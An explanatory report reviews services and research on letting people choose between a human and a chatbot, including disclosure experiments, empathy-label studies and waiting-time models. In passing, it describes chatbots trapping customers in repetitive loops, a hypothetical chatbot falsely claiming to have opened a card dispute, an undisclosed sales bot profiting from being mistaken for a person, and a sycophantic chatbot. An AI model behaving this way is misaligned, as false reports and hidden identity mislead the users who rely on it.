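# Letting users choose between human and machine help at the start of a conversation

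## What is the choice, and where do people meet it?

Organisations that answer questions from the public now often use both people and chatbots, which are AI systems that converse in text or speech. In many services the organisation decides which of the two a person meets first, but some services let the person choose at the start of the conversation. The choice may appear as a pair of buttons in a chat window or as an option in a telephone menu.

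A customer finds a charge on her credit card bill that she does not recognise. She opens the chat window on the card company's website and sees the question "Would you like to chat with our AI assistant or talk to a person?" above two buttons, "Chat with AI" and "Talk to a person". The customer is invented, but the wording is the default text of Let the Visitor Choose, a feature that SiteGPT, a company that sells chatbots for websites, describes in its documentation.

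Suppose the card company uses that feature. If she presses the AI button, the question disappears, she types her problem and the chatbot replies. The same happens if she ignores both buttons and starts typing. If she presses the person button, the result depends on the time of day and the company's settings. During staff hours, the window can connect her to the team at once, and she waits there for a reply. At other times, she has to confirm her request, the chatbot stops answering, and she may have to leave contact details. Her messages then wait until an employee reads them, so if she asks for a person at eleven at night, she may well not get a reply until the next day.

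Her choice matters because she has a deadline. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the US regulator for consumer finance, explains in *How do I dispute a charge on my credit card bill?* that to protect her rights she must send the card company a written notice within 60 days after the charge appeared on her bill. The company then generally has 30 days to confirm that it received the notice. The US Federal Trade Commission advises customers to send a letter even after they have disputed a charge online. So neither button fully protects her, and a good helper, human or machine, would tell her that.

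A bad one could make her miss the deadline. The CFPB's *Chatbots in consumer finance*, published in June 2023, quotes a bank customer who heard from two chat agents in turn that a dispute would be opened. The dispute never appeared, and by then the customer was talking to a third agent. The complaint doesn't make clear whether these agents were programs or employees reading from a script. The customer had no way to reach "a person who can actually resolve the situation". That phrase is a fair description of a human option, which requires a working route to a person with the authority to deal with the matter. An employee who can only repeat the company's policy does not meet that requirement.

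### The opening choice and four arrangements like it

An opening choice is an explicit offer of help from either a person or an AI system, made before help begins. Users who have to guess the phrase that summons an employee haven't been given an explicit offer. An offer that comes after a chatbot has asked six questions is too late to count, because help, or an attempt at it, has already begun. An opening choice still has a default, which is the helper users get if they don't choose. In SiteGPT's version, the default is the AI.

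Disclosure differs from choice. It means telling the user that the helper is an AI system, whether or not a person is also available. A customer can know that she is typing to a program and still have no way to reach a person. One person who complained to the CFPB knew that a "virtual assistant" was sending them in circles, and expected a late fee because no one was there to take the payment.

In a chatbot-first service, everyone starts with the AI system and may pass to a person later. A transfer in either direction is called a handoff, and how easily it happens varies greatly. AARP, the US organisation for older people, warns that there is no universal "magic word" for reaching an employee, because companies use different systems. By default, SiteGPT's AI hands over when a visitor asks for a person, when the matter is urgent, or when an unhelpful answer has left the visitor frustrated.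 If a business writes its own rules, they replace all of these defaults, and a typed request for a person may no longer be enough unless the new rules include it.

Other services put a person first and use the AI system as the fallback when staff are busy or off duty. *Customer Service Operations* (2026) presents a mathematical model of staffing that combines this arrangement with an opening choice. Each customer picks a live agent, a chatbot or neither, based on personal preference, the expected time, and the chances of getting through and of being transferred. A customer who picks the agent but finds the agent busy can leave or try the chatbot, which never has a queue. The model assumes that customers know the expected time and these chances, and that everyone who gets through has their request resolved. But the woman with the disputed charge doesn't know how long she will wait or whether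 either helper can open a dispute.

Finally, a provider may route people without telling them. Some English GP surgeries (family doctors' practices) use an AI receptionist, often named Emma, to answer the phone. Healthwatch Doncaster's *Talking to a computer when you ring your GP* (2026), a report by a local patients' body, found that every surgery with such a system can keep a list of phone numbers that go straight to a person. Practice managers value the list highly, but almost no patients know it exists. Healthwatch handled complaints about vulnerable people who were already on the list, though nobody had told them or their relatives. Silent routing can work in the user's favour, but patients who don't know about the list can't ask to join it, and at some surgeries the only way to ask is by email or an online form.

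| Arrangement | Who decides | When | What the user knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening choice | The user | Before help begins | That there are two kinds of helper, and which one he or she picked |
| Disclosure alone | The provider | Before the user arrives | That the helper is an AI system, and perhaps nothing about reaching a person |
| Chatbot-first service with an exit | The provider at the start; later the user or the provider's handoff rules | Partway through | Often that a person exists, less often how to reach one |
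| Person first, AI as fallback | The provider at the start; later the user or a staff timetable | When staff are busy or off duty | That a person is the usual helper |
| Silent routing | The provider | Usually before help begins | Little or nothing about why this helper answered |

One product can produce several of these. SiteGPT shows its question on websites and WhatsApp, but on Messenger, Slack and email the same business's conversations start with the AI and no question appears. On WhatsApp, if the business switches off human support while a visitor still has the two buttons on screen, a tap on the person button goes to the AI. The user then has a mismatch, because the helper is not the kind they chose. When it is, there is a choice match. A vendor's manual is evidence that the feature exists, but not of how many businesses switch it on or how their customers fare.

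### Customer service, health and public services

In commercial customer service the stakes are mostly money and time, though a wrongly frozen credit report can also delay a mortgage. Banks adopted chatbots early, in large part to save money, with reported savings of roughly $0.70 per interaction. The CFPB reported that all ten of the largest US commercial banks used them by 2023, and that about 37% of the US population had interacted with one in 2022. The complaints it collected describe "doom loops", in which customers keep getting the same unhelpful replies and can't reach an employee. Much of the industry then relied on simple programs that matched keywords or followed a menu, so the complaints are a poor guide to what a chatbot can do in late 2026. But a more capable chatbot does not by itself give customers a way to reach an employee.

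People who call a doctor's surgery may be in pain and often need an appointment that day. Emma, an AI receptionist, asks callers why they are ringing, takes their details and sends a written request to the surgery, where a member of staff reads it and decides what happens next. Healthwatch Doncaster heard from a woman who needed to be seen that day. The system kept repeating itself and told her to go to the emergency department, and she hung up in tears. The surgery would count that call as answered in its figures. The Next Web's *AI receptionists seem like a dangerous idea* describes a stroke patient in South Yorkshire whose speech the AI receptionist could not follow. She changed doctors, and the surgery has since stopped using the system.

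Healthwatch acknowledges in its report that people mostly contact it when something has gone wrong, but it also found that many patients, especially younger ones, much prefer Emma, the chatbot. They ring, say what they need and wait for a reply, without queuing or explaining themselves to a receptionist. Both they and the patients who reported problems reached the chatbot first. Staff at the surgery set how many times a caller must ask before reaching a person, though many surgeries did not know they could change such settings.

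The US Social Security Administration (SSA), which pays pensions and disability benefits, comes closer to an opening choice. Callers to its national number can use automated services at any hour or, on weekdays between 8 am and 7 pm, ask for an employee. They have few alternatives if the call fails, and KFF Health News' *Social Security Praises Its New Chatbot* notes that they tend to be older, disabled or otherwise vulnerable. The SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Social Security Administration's Telephone Metrics* (2025) shows what asking for a person involved in the 2025 financial year:

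| | January 2025 (the peak) | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Published average speed of answer | 30 minutes | 7 minutes |
| Average wait for callers who stayed on the line | 1 hour 40 minutes | 19 minutes |
| Average wait for a callback | 2 hours 32 minutes | 1 hour 2 minutes |

The published figure is so much lower because the agency records a wait of zero for callers who accept a callback. It doesn't tell these callers when to expect the call, and it cancels any callback that staff have not made by the end of the day. About 25 million calls that year ended without service. AARP's *How AI Is Changing Social Security Customer Service* describes an 84-year-old in Alaska who needed to update her bank details and could not reach a live representative on either the local or the national number. She says the callback she requested never came.

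Automation handled almost 2.9 million calls a month, up from about 300,000 the year before. Many of those callers presumably got what they needed quickly, but the agency cannot confirm this from its post-call survey, which is open only to callers who speak to an employee.

### Emotional support and crisis lines

When someone wants to talk about a bad week, part of what they may want is for somebody to listen, so whether the helper is a human or a machine matters more than it does when they need to correct an account or file a form. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) examines why people choose a human or an AI for this kind of support and what follows from that choice, partly through live conversations with one or the other.

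Plenty of people already take such troubles to a general-purpose chatbot, where they start with the machine and may then be offered human help. According to OpenAI's *Crisis Helpline Support in ChatGPT*, a user may see a small message with a link to a helpline when OpenAI's systems detect possible distress. This message appears partway through a conversation, not as a choice at the start. A user who follows the link has to start again with a stranger, because the helplines are independent and OpenAI does not pass the conversation on.

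On a crisis line, a life may depend on whether the person stays in the conversation. Several large services decide for the user who will help. In the United States, crisis counsellors staff the more than 200 centres of the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO). Australia's Lifeline promises support only from real people and, in *Our promise*, gives this as the reason there can be a wait. While people wait, a bot called "Lifeline bot" collects some information for the crisis supporter. At Crisis Text Line, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, users get an automated first message and then a trained volunteer, usually within five minutes. Both services use automation at the start, but neither lets users choose it instead of a person.

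### "Human" and "machine" overlap

Staff and AI often share the work behind the two buttons, even though the buttons suggest two separate kinds of help. *Reimagining Customer Service Journeys with LLMs* (Meincke and Terwiesch, 2025) describes six ways for staff to share work with large language models, the technology behind current chatbots. These range from an employee writing every reply while the AI only checks for mistakes, either during the conversation or afterwards, to the chatbot writing and sending every reply while managers review a sample later. In between, the AI may suggest several options to an employee, draft a complete answer for the employee to approve and send, or answer as a chatbot while an employee approves each message before it appears.

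The last two of these are nearly the same process, in which a program writes the words and a person approves them. They differ mainly in the name on the message and how closely the employee reads it. Yet a customer would probably meet the first of the two under "Talk to a person" and the second under "Chat with AI".

Providers do not always know how much their own service mixes human and machine help. Neville (2025), in *When Help Isn't Fully Human*, interviewed volunteers at Crisis Text Line and found that some used ChatGPT on their own initiative. One looked up advice, picked a point or two, added their own idea and sent the result to the person in crisis. Another pasted in excerpts of real conversations to get suggestions. The peer-support platform Koko went further and had an AI model rewrite supporters' messages without the informed consent of the people receiving them, which caused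 a public outcry. Someone who presses the person button can reasonably expect a person to be responsible for the answer, but it is harder to promise that the person also wrote it.

### The arguments for and against offering it

Supporters of the choice appeal first to autonomy, because people differ in whom they want to tell about a debt or an illness and can decide that for themselves. An open offer may also earn trust, since nobody discovers halfway through that the helper was a program. It also lets people choose a human before they get stuck with an automated system. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1609* (2026), an analysis of a bill, since enacted, on access to human customer service, records a trade union's complaint that automated systems leave customers in repetitive loops with their problems unsolved.

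The arguments against offering the choice include the cost of keeping staff available and the queues that form when many people ask for them. Business groups told the same committee that an earlier draft, with its time limits for reaching an employee, would raise costs and rush staff into mistakes. Some surgeries in South Yorkshire said they could neither afford nor recruit more receptionists. Users also have to pick a helper before knowing what either can do. The woman with the disputed charge has to guess whether the chatbot can open a dispute and whether the person could do it sooner.

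## What changes when people are told they are talking to a machine?

Letting users choose between a person and a machine at the start of a conversation requires telling them which is which, and knowing may change how they behave and what they think of the answer. Researchers have mostly studied this effect without offering a choice. They tell some people that the helper is a machine, tell others that it is a person or tell them nothing, and compare the groups.

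### From sales calls to live chats

The best-known experiment, reported in *Machines vs. Humans* (Luo, Tong and colleagues, 2019), randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to six conditions for highly structured sales calls about renewing a loan. Some customers spoke to a proficient employee, some to an inexperienced one, and the rest to a voice chatbot that disclosed it was a machine before the conversation, later, or not at all.

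When customers were not told they were talking to a chatbot, it sold as well as proficient employees and four times as well as inexperienced ones. Telling them before the conversation cut the purchase rate by more than 79.7%, to about a fifth of what it was. Customers who knew were curt, kept the calls much shorter and thought the chatbot less knowledgeable and less empathetic. The purchase rate fell less when customers were told later, and among those who had used AI before.

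These customers had not asked for help. A company called to sell them something, and learning that the caller was a machine gave them an easy reason to end the call early. Someone who opens a chat window to get a charge removed has a reason to stay. When the company did not disclose the chatbot, customers on the phone could also mistake it for an employee, and the 79.7% figure largely measures how much the company gained from that mistake.

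Another field experiment with voice calls found a much smaller effect. *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design* describes calls from a truck-sharing platform's chatbot to 11,000 drivers. Disclosure at the start of the call reduced the probability of a response by around 11%, while filler words and interjections in the chatbot's speech raised it by over 5.6%. Sounding more human still improved results when the chatbot disclosed that it was a machine.

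Current text chatbots can apparently sell as well as people even when they disclose that they are machines. *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) reports a vendor's trial of its own AI sales agent, which carried the line "I'm an AI shopping assistant". On 20 websites with human chat staff, 11.26% of visitors who engaged with the AI went on to buy, book or become a sales lead, compared with 11.20% of those who engaged with an employee. The vendor had an interest in this result. The trial also can't isolate the effect of disclosure, because every visitor offered the AI saw the disclosure, and the percentages exclude visitors who closed the chat window when they saw the word "AI".

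*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) randomly varied what people were told about the chatbot. In July 2026, 1,500 UK adults discussed a policy issue with a chatbot that argued for one side. One group saw no label, another saw a prominent AI label before and during the chat, and a third saw the same label along with the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without a label and by 13.1 points with one. People felt about equally warm towards the chatbot with or without the label.

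The label told participants almost nothing new. In every group, 98–99% said afterwards that they had talked to an AI chatbot, and 29.5% of those who saw no label remembered seeing one. Showing participants the chatbot's instructions did tell them something new, and it cut the chatbot's influence to 6.3 points. For a customer choosing between human and machine help, knowing whether the card company has told the chatbot to settle complaints or to talk customers out of them could matter more than knowing that it is a machine.

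A basic AI label also made little difference when people discussed their own lives. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,610 people talked through a real dilemma with a sycophantic chatbot, one that tends to tell users what they want to hear. Those who saw the basic label judged the chatbot much as those who saw no label did. A label that warned of the sycophancy lowered people's trust in the chatbot, but they felt just as understood and cared for.

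Labels could matter more when people would otherwise believe they were dealing with a person, but the evidence on this conflicts. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* tested written arguments about policy. Without a label, 39% of readers thought a person had written the message, 31% thought an AI had, and the rest weren't sure. Nearly everyone who saw a label believed it, but the arguments were about equally persuasive whether they were labeled as written by a human or by an AI.

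In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) had people who believed a conspiracy theory about COVID-19 debate it with a chatbot. Those who knew it was an AI lost about 7 points of confidence in the theory on average, while those who thought they were debating a person, such as a journalist or a trainee social worker, lost about 13. The second figure excludes 87 people who doubted that their partner was human. Participants saw the labelled AI as less neutral, though the researchers had expected the label to help by making the chatbot seem neutral and unthreatening. An earlier experiment with the same method but a wider range of conspiracy theories had found no difference between the labels. Ballot and colleagues suspect that people are more wary of the source when the topic is health. If so, the label may matter more to a patient asking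 about symptoms than to a customer asking about a parcel.

### Separating the words from the label

People who write about a breakup or a bad week usually want some sign that whoever replies has understood. To find out how disclosure affects people's reactions to a reply, researchers have to separate what the reply says from who the reader thinks wrote it. They collect replies from people and from an AI system, then show each reply to some readers as human-written and to others as AI-written, whatever its real origin. If readers prefer the AI system's replies under both labels, the preference comes from the words. If the same reply scores lower when readers think an AI wrote it, the difference is the label penalty.

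In an early experiment, reported in Yin, Jia and Wakslak's *AI can help people feel heard* (2024), participants described a difficult situation of their own and received a reply from either a person or Bing Chat, a Microsoft chatbot. The chatbot's replies made them feel more heard than the human ones, but they felt less heard when they believed that an AI had replied. The two effects cancelled out when participants were told truthfully who had replied, as they would be in everyday use. They then felt equally heard by the AI and the person, according to *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, which summarises the experiment.

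More recently, Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, ran two preregistered experiments, which means that they published their hypotheses and methods beforehand. They used 100 short pieces of advice to a friend facing a breakup, half by people and half by GPT-4, a 2023 language model. Each participant rated five of them on a five-point scale. The 641 people in the first experiment gave these average ratings for overall quality:

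| Who really wrote the advice | Readers told "human" | Readers told nothing | Readers told "AI" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person | 3.64 | 3.60 | 3.52 |
| GPT-4 | 4.13 | 4.08 | 3.91 |

Readers preferred GPT-4's advice whatever the label, and the label had no statistically significant effect. Even with honest labels, GPT-4's advice scored 3.91 and the human advice 3.64. Readers also thought GPT-4's advice showed a better understanding of the friend's feelings and more willingness to help. The AI label may still have lowered ratings slightly, because every average was a little lower under it than under the human label, and Festor and colleagues had set a strict threshold for significance. The label was also easy to miss, and they had to exclude 288 of the original 931 participants because those participants couldn't correctly recall their instructions.

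In the second experiment, 500 people saw the label repeated on every page, next to a picture of a person or a robot. This time, the average quality rating was lower under the AI label (3.60) than under the human label (3.91), a gap about half as large as GPT-4's lead over the human writers. The AI label also lowered ratings of emotional empathy, from 3.41 to 3.08. It had no significant effect on how well the author seemed to understand the friend or how much the author seemed to want to help.

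Festor and colleagues found a penalty for the AI label, but it was smaller and less consistent than they had expected from earlier work. Their readers were judging advice to somebody else, and none of them needed comfort at the time. The texts were also those that earlier readers had found most human-sounding, which may have made the AI label less off-putting than it would be on a typical chatbot's reply.

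Other recent experiments found larger penalties. *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?* applies the same design to replies from ChatGPT and from physicians on an online forum. Readers rated ChatGPT's replies as more empathic than physicians' replies, whichever label they carried, and rated replies from either source as more empathic when they thought a physician had written them. Both effects were large, and readers gave the highest ratings to ChatGPT's replies when they were labeled as a physician's. *Calibrating trust in generative artificial intelligence for clinical communication* cites nine studies by Rubin and colleagues, with 6,282 participants, in which people found the same AI-written replies more supportive when they thought a human had sent them.

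People can also prefer the human when the labels are true. Dolan (2026), in *AI therapy is rated higher for empathy*, reports on 84 trainee psychologists who rated excerpts from three real therapy sessions and three generated by ChatGPT. They preferred the ChatGPT excerpts when they didn't know the source, and the human ones when they did. The group was small and had a professional stake in the answer, and the researchers had already misled them about the sources in an earlier round. Comparisons under true labels are the relevant ones for a choice at the start of a conversation, and so far one experiment has favoured the AI, another the human and a third neither.

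*AI-Generated Empathy*, a research review, finds two opposing effects throughout this literature. People rate replies written by AI systems as more empathic, but they rate a reply lower when they believe an AI wrote it. The size of that drop seems to depend on how prominent the label is, who is judging and how much the subject matters to them.

### When people work behind the chatbot

A company can also disclose that employees are working behind a chatbot. Gnewuch, Morana and colleagues (2023), in *More Than a Bot?*, tested this with 8,966 customers of a telecommunications company in February 2019. All of them opened a chat with "Lisa, an automated chatbot". When the software had a low confidence level for its recognition of a request, it passed the message to an employee, who could approve a suggested reply, edit it or write a new one. The study randomly assigned customers to four groups.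 The first read at the start that a human colleague would answer if Lisa didn't know, the second learned of the colleague only when one stepped in, the third received both notices, and the fourth received neither.

Customers who saw the opening notice wrote longer messages, averaging 8.75 words against 7.12 among those who saw neither notice, and came closer to writing full sentences. Gnewuch and colleagues give the example of a customer who types "wrong bill" to a program but greets an employee and explains the problem. Lisa handled short commands better, so the more polite messages went to staff more often. Employees sent an average of 0.74 replies per chat when customers saw no notice, 1.03 when they saw the opening notice and 1.26 when they saw both. Gnewuch and colleagues estimate that the extra work raised the cost of human involvement by 38–70%. They found no difference in how fully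 customers' problems were resolved.

A follow-up experiment with 288 people suggested that the desire to make a good impression was one reason. Participants who knew that an employee might be reading cared more about the impression they made, and those who cared more wrote more as they would to a person. The chatbot, Lisa, matched each message to a list of known requests and sent a prepared answer. Current chatbots handle full sentences easily, so telling people that an employee might be reading would probably create less extra work today.

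People are likely to care what an employee thinks of them. Gnewuch and colleagues cite earlier research in which customers felt freer to ask a chatbot naive questions because they didn't expect it to judge them. A customer who presses "Chat with AI" because she is embarrassed about a debt may be counting on not being judged, but she can't tell from the button whether staff read the conversation.

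The opening notice also made customers' language slightly more negative and led them to ask for an employee more often, although 96.7% of all chats contained no such request. It may still be better to mention the employees early. In an earlier study that Gnewuch and colleagues review, Huang and Dootson found that customers became more aggressive when they did not learn of the option to reach an employee until after the chatbot had failed.

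### The case for saying nothing

If disclosure can lower sales and ratings, a company might prefer not to disclose. *Chatbots can help improve sales…provided you don’t reveal it’s a chatbot* (2020), a press release from the Fox School of Business at Luo's university, makes the commercial case in its title. This is a weak argument about what is good for users, because a lost sale is a loss to the seller, and some of the customers who ended the call early may have been better off without the loan.

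A more serious argument against disclosure is that users may benefit less from the same words when they know a machine wrote them. Ballot and colleagues found that participants gave up more of a false belief when they thought a person was talking to them, and Yin and colleagues found that participants felt less heard when they thought a reply came from an AI.

That drawback is often small, though. Most people who use a chatbot now know what it is, and telling them so does no harm. Disclosure can even help. In two of the earlier studies that Gnewuch and colleagues review, it lowered customers' expectations, which made the chatbot more likely to exceed them, and it made customers more likely to stay with a company after a service failure, though less likely to stay when the matter was critical.

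Part of the label penalty may also be sound judgement. Festor and colleagues measured emotional empathy by asking whether the author seemed to experience "similar emotions or situations" to the friend's. Readers who learn that a program wrote the advice have a good reason to give a lower score on this question. A lower score for the quality of identical advice is harder to justify, though a reader who can't check the advice may reasonably treat its author as a clue to its reliability.

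Disclosure also matters because it lets people consent to the kind of help they get. People turn to peer support to hear from another person, but in a trial that became public in 2023, the support platform Koko had the language model GPT-3 draft replies, which human supporters could edit or send unchanged. In Koko's defense, a human supporter was still involved, and the AI-drafted messages may have been more comforting, as the experiments on wording make plausible. But the recipients had not given informed consent, so they had no proper chance to decide whether better wording was worth having less of the supporter's own voice.

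There is evidence that people care whether a machine was involved even when a human sends the message. *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (2025) describes an experiment in which readers thought the sender of an apology or a thank-you note less warm when it was labelled as written with AI help. The same label made no significant difference to a boast. In *The illusion of empathy*, Dorigoni and Giardino (2025) tested messages about a birth and a terminal illness, and found that people valued them less when they came from ChatGPT or another emotionally distant source than when they came from a close friend. In messages of apology, thanks or emotional support, people want to know that someone made an effort for them. Using AI to correct spelling removes little of that effort and probably doesn't need to be disclosed, but using it to draft a message of comfort removes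 much more.

Secrecy also tends to fail. Most participants in Gnewuch and colleagues' follow-up experiment wanted to know about any human involvement, and participants said they would feel fooled and lose trust in a company that had deliberately hidden it. These participants were imagining the situation, but Koko's trial caused a public outcry. Human helpers also suffer when readers have to guess who wrote a reply. In the experiment with forum replies, a physician's words seemed less empathic to readers who thought ChatGPT had written them. If services hide their use of AI, more people will have reason to suspect replies that a person wrote.

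Luo and colleagues found that disclosing the machine late in the conversation did less harm to sales, but by then the user has already spent time on it and may have described a debt or an illness. A choice at the start prevents late disclosure because its buttons identify the machine before the user types anything. In any case, EU law has required providers since August 2026 to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system.

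### Told about a helper, not offered another

None of these experiments let people choose between a human and a machine. Luo and colleagues' customers could listen to the chatbot or end the call, but they couldn't switch to an employee, so the results don't show how many of those who refused the loan would have accepted it from a person. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr required participants to exchange at least two rounds of messages with the chatbot, so they couldn't observe who would have left on seeing the label. Lisa's customers came closest to having a choice because they could ask for an employee, but the notice promised one only if the chatbot didn't know the answer.

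*People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* makes the same criticism of most earlier work on empathy, in which researchers assigned people to a human or an AI instead of letting them choose. Ratings are a poor substitute for that choice. Someone who rates a chatbot's reply slightly lower because of its label might still prefer it to waiting on hold for half an hour, and someone who rates it higher might still want to talk to a person.

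## Which helper do people choose for a practical problem, and why?

People with a practical problem, such as a lost parcel or a charge they don't recognise, mostly want someone to solve it quickly. A chatbot usually answers at once, while an employee often has a queue but is more likely to solve the problem. Which is quicker depends on how long each takes and how often the chatbot fails.

### The time each choice takes

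Suppose an employee takes 15 minutes to deal with a request, including the queue. A chatbot takes 2 minutes and succeeds with probability p. If it fails, the customer still has to spend the 15 minutes on the employee. A customer who tries the chatbot first therefore spends, on average:

2 + (1 − p) × 15 minutes

This is less than 15 minutes when p exceeds 2/15, or about 13%, so even a chatbot that fails six times out of seven would save customers a little time on average. At a success rate of 70%, the average is 6.5 minutes, less than half the time the employee takes. Seven in ten customers finish in 2 minutes, but the other three spend 17, which is longer than if they had gone straight to the employee.

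Trying the chatbot first saves time on average only if its success rate is higher than the time it takes divided by the time the employee takes, so a slow chatbot has to succeed much more often. If the chatbot asks questions for 8 minutes before it gives up and the employee takes about 15 minutes, the chatbot has to succeed more than 53% of the time.

| Chatbot's success rate | Average time if the chatbot takes 2 minutes | Average time if the chatbot takes 8 minutes |
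|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15.5 minutes | 21.5 minutes |
| 40% | 11 minutes | 17 minutes |
| 70% | 6.5 minutes | 12.5 minutes |
| 90% | 3.5 minutes | 9.5 minutes |

The formula assumes that customers notice when the chatbot has failed and can reach the employee from the chat. If a chatbot wrongly tells the woman with the disputed charge that it has opened a dispute, she may lose far more than 17 minutes, because the 60 days she has to dispute the charge are still running.

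### How often chatbots solved the problem

The most detailed study of this choice is *Deploying Chatbots in Customer Service* (Kagan, Dada and Hathaway, 2025). The researchers first asked a total of 400 people in the United States, in June 2022 and July 2023, to describe a recent customer service contact with either a chatbot or an employee. In each range below, the lower figure is from 2022 and the higher one from 2023.

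| | Chatbot | Employee |
|---|---|---|
| Waited less than a minute | 75–79% | 24–33% |
| Got the problem solved | 34–42% | 79–87% |
| Average satisfaction, out of 5 | 2.2–2.3 | 3.0–3.3 |

Most respondents who dealt with an employee had waited less than three minutes, and most chatbot conversations lasted at least three. If the employee takes 7 minutes in all and the chatbot takes 3, the chatbot has to succeed 43% of the time to be worth trying first, slightly more often than the chatbots in the survey did. Many people who preferred a person in those years were therefore probably right about which was quicker. If an employee had taken 15 minutes and a chatbot 2, even the surveyed chatbots would have been worth trying first.

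When the chatbot failed, users could also face more than a second wait. In 2022, it transferred 23% of its users to another agent, but a further 30% had to call a different number themselves.

Today's chatbots probably succeed more often, but a better language model doesn't prevent every failure. Kagan and colleagues point out that a chatbot may fail because the company hasn't authorised it to act, for instance on a large financial transaction.

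In the 2023 survey, respondents also gave the reason for their usual preference. More than half (54%) preferred employees because employees can handle more complicated requests, and 16% because they like dealing with a human. Another 17% preferred chatbots because chatbots are faster to reach, and 12% because they don't like dealing with a human.

Many respondents had no choice about the kind of help they described. According to Kagan and colleagues, 27% of chatbot users in 2022 and 39% in 2023 recalled being offered different kinds of help, compared with about half of those who dealt with an employee. Chatbot users' satisfaction scores therefore come partly from people who got a chatbot without asking for one.

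### Three reasons for choosing a person

A customer who presses "Talk to a person" may expect, perhaps correctly, that the chatbot will fail. She may also dislike starting with any helper who might have to pass her on to another. Kagan and colleagues call this gatekeeper aversion. Or she may have algorithm aversion, which means she avoids the chatbot because it is a machine, even if it would do the job as well as a person.

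All three reasons lead a customer to choose a human, but a company would have to respond to each differently. A more capable chatbot would win over a customer who expects it to fail. A customer with gatekeeper aversion might try the chatbot if she could reach an employee without a long second wait when it failed. Neither change would do much to persuade someone who doesn't want to deal with a machine at all.

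To tell these reasons apart, Kagan and colleagues ran an experiment in which participants knew how likely the chatbot was to fail. The 597 participants whose answers passed all the checks each made 33 choices between two ways of completing a simulated service request. The option representing the employee had a wait in line followed by certain success. The option representing the chatbot had no wait at first but a chance of failure, which led to a wait and then a second helper.

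In one of these choices, the employee route took 20 seconds in line and 20 seconds of service. The chatbot took 20 seconds and had a 50% chance of failing, which added another 40 seconds, so both routes took 40 seconds on average. Kagan and colleagues then varied the success rate, the chatbot's speed and the wait after a failure. In every set of 11 choices, the employee was faster on average in five, the chatbot was faster in five, and they tied in one. Someone who cared only about average time would choose the chatbot about 5.5 times out of 11. About half the participants faced times twice as long.

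Participants had a reason to choose carefully, because they had to sit through three of their choices in real time before they got their fixed payment. Kagan and colleagues randomly assigned them to three versions:

| Version | What participants saw | What could put them off the chatbot route |
|---|---|---|
| No labels, no uncertainty | Two unnamed routes, one of which always had two service stages of known length | The transfer between stages |
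| No labels, uncertainty | Two unnamed routes, one of which might need a second stage | The transfer and the risk |
| Labels and uncertainty | The same routes, presented as a live agent and a chatbot | The transfer, the risk and the machine |

Without labels or uncertainty, participants chose the two-stage route in an average of 4.47 out of 11 choices when times were short and 4.32 when they were long. They knew how long each route would take and still gave up some time to avoid a transfer. They chose the two-stage route even less often when its second stage became uncertain. Across the versions, whenever the two-stage route was faster on average, the share of participants who took it was 10 to 70 percentage points lower than if they had considered only time.

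Labeling the routes as a live agent and a chatbot made much less difference, lowering the chatbot's share by at most another 10 points. This effect was statistically significant only when times were long, and only narrowly so. In this experiment, people avoided the chatbot route mostly because it had two stages, not because a machine handled the first one.

### Is it a mistake to avoid a gatekeeper?

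Gatekeeper aversion makes people spend more time getting help on average, but it can be sensible. A customer with 15 minutes left of her lunch break can't risk a route that sometimes takes 17, even if it usually takes 2. Transfers can also be unpleasant for reasons other than waiting, such as having to explain the problem again. *Customer Service Operations*, by the same researchers, accounts for this in its staffing model by assuming that customers mind a cold transfer, where they start again, more than a warm one, where the first helper passes on what it has learned.

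A chatbot's failure can also undermine the human help that follows. Harvard D3, a research institute at Harvard University, describes a study of services that start everyone with a chatbot. After the chatbot had failed, customers who got a very fast reply from an employee suspected they were still talking to a bot. Slower replies helped rebuild their trust.

Kagan and colleagues estimated that, when the choice came with labels, participants weighed the delay after a failure about 1.23 times as heavily as the same delay on the direct route. If customers felt the same about minutes as these participants did about seconds, a 2-minute chatbot would need to succeed about 30% of the time, rather than 13%, to be worth trying before a 15-minute employee. A good chatbot should succeed more often than that, so gatekeeper aversion of this size would rarely justify avoiding one unless the customer had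 a deadline or expected a bad transfer.

It is uncertain, though, whether these findings apply to waits of minutes rather than seconds. Participants waited 40 or 80 seconds on average, had no real problem to solve, and could lose only time. Doubling the times lowered the chatbot's share by 4.4 points, which suggests people may avoid it more when waits are long. Real customers also rarely know the chatbot's success rate.

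### How much do people avoid machines as such?

Before the main experiment, Kagan and colleagues tested whether people preferred an employee when everything else was equal. In one test, 113 people tried each helper for 20 seconds and then picked one for a longer interaction; 56 picked the employee and 57 the chatbot. In another, 100 people chose between two-stage processes that differed only in whether they started with an employee or a chatbot, and 49 chose the employee. People who had to start with a gatekeeper didn't seem to care whether it was a human or a machine.

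However, the "employee" in these tests was only a label and some pictures on a screen, so Kagan and colleagues later ran an experiment in which two research assistants played the employee in a live chat. Participants chose the chatbot 7 percentage points less often than when the employee was simulated. The assistants followed a short script and did little more than ask for the "issue type", so a real conversation might make a bigger difference.

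In another version, participants had to hold down a button while the employee served them, but press a series of keys for the chatbot. This lowered the chatbot's share by about 10 points. Kagan and colleagues interpret the drop as algorithm aversion, because holding the button was meant to feel more like dealing with a person. But some participants may have chosen the employee because holding one button was easier.

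Research on other tasks also suggests that algorithm aversion is usually modest and depends on the situation. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results from two decades of experiments with 76,142 people. On average, consumers responded slightly more negatively to AI, by about a fifth of a standard deviation. They argue that this resistance is changing quickly and often results from how researchers study it. A separate analysis of more than 160 studies, summarised by MIT Sloan, found that people prefer AI when they consider it more capable than humans and the task doesn't require personalisation, such as predicting a product's sales.

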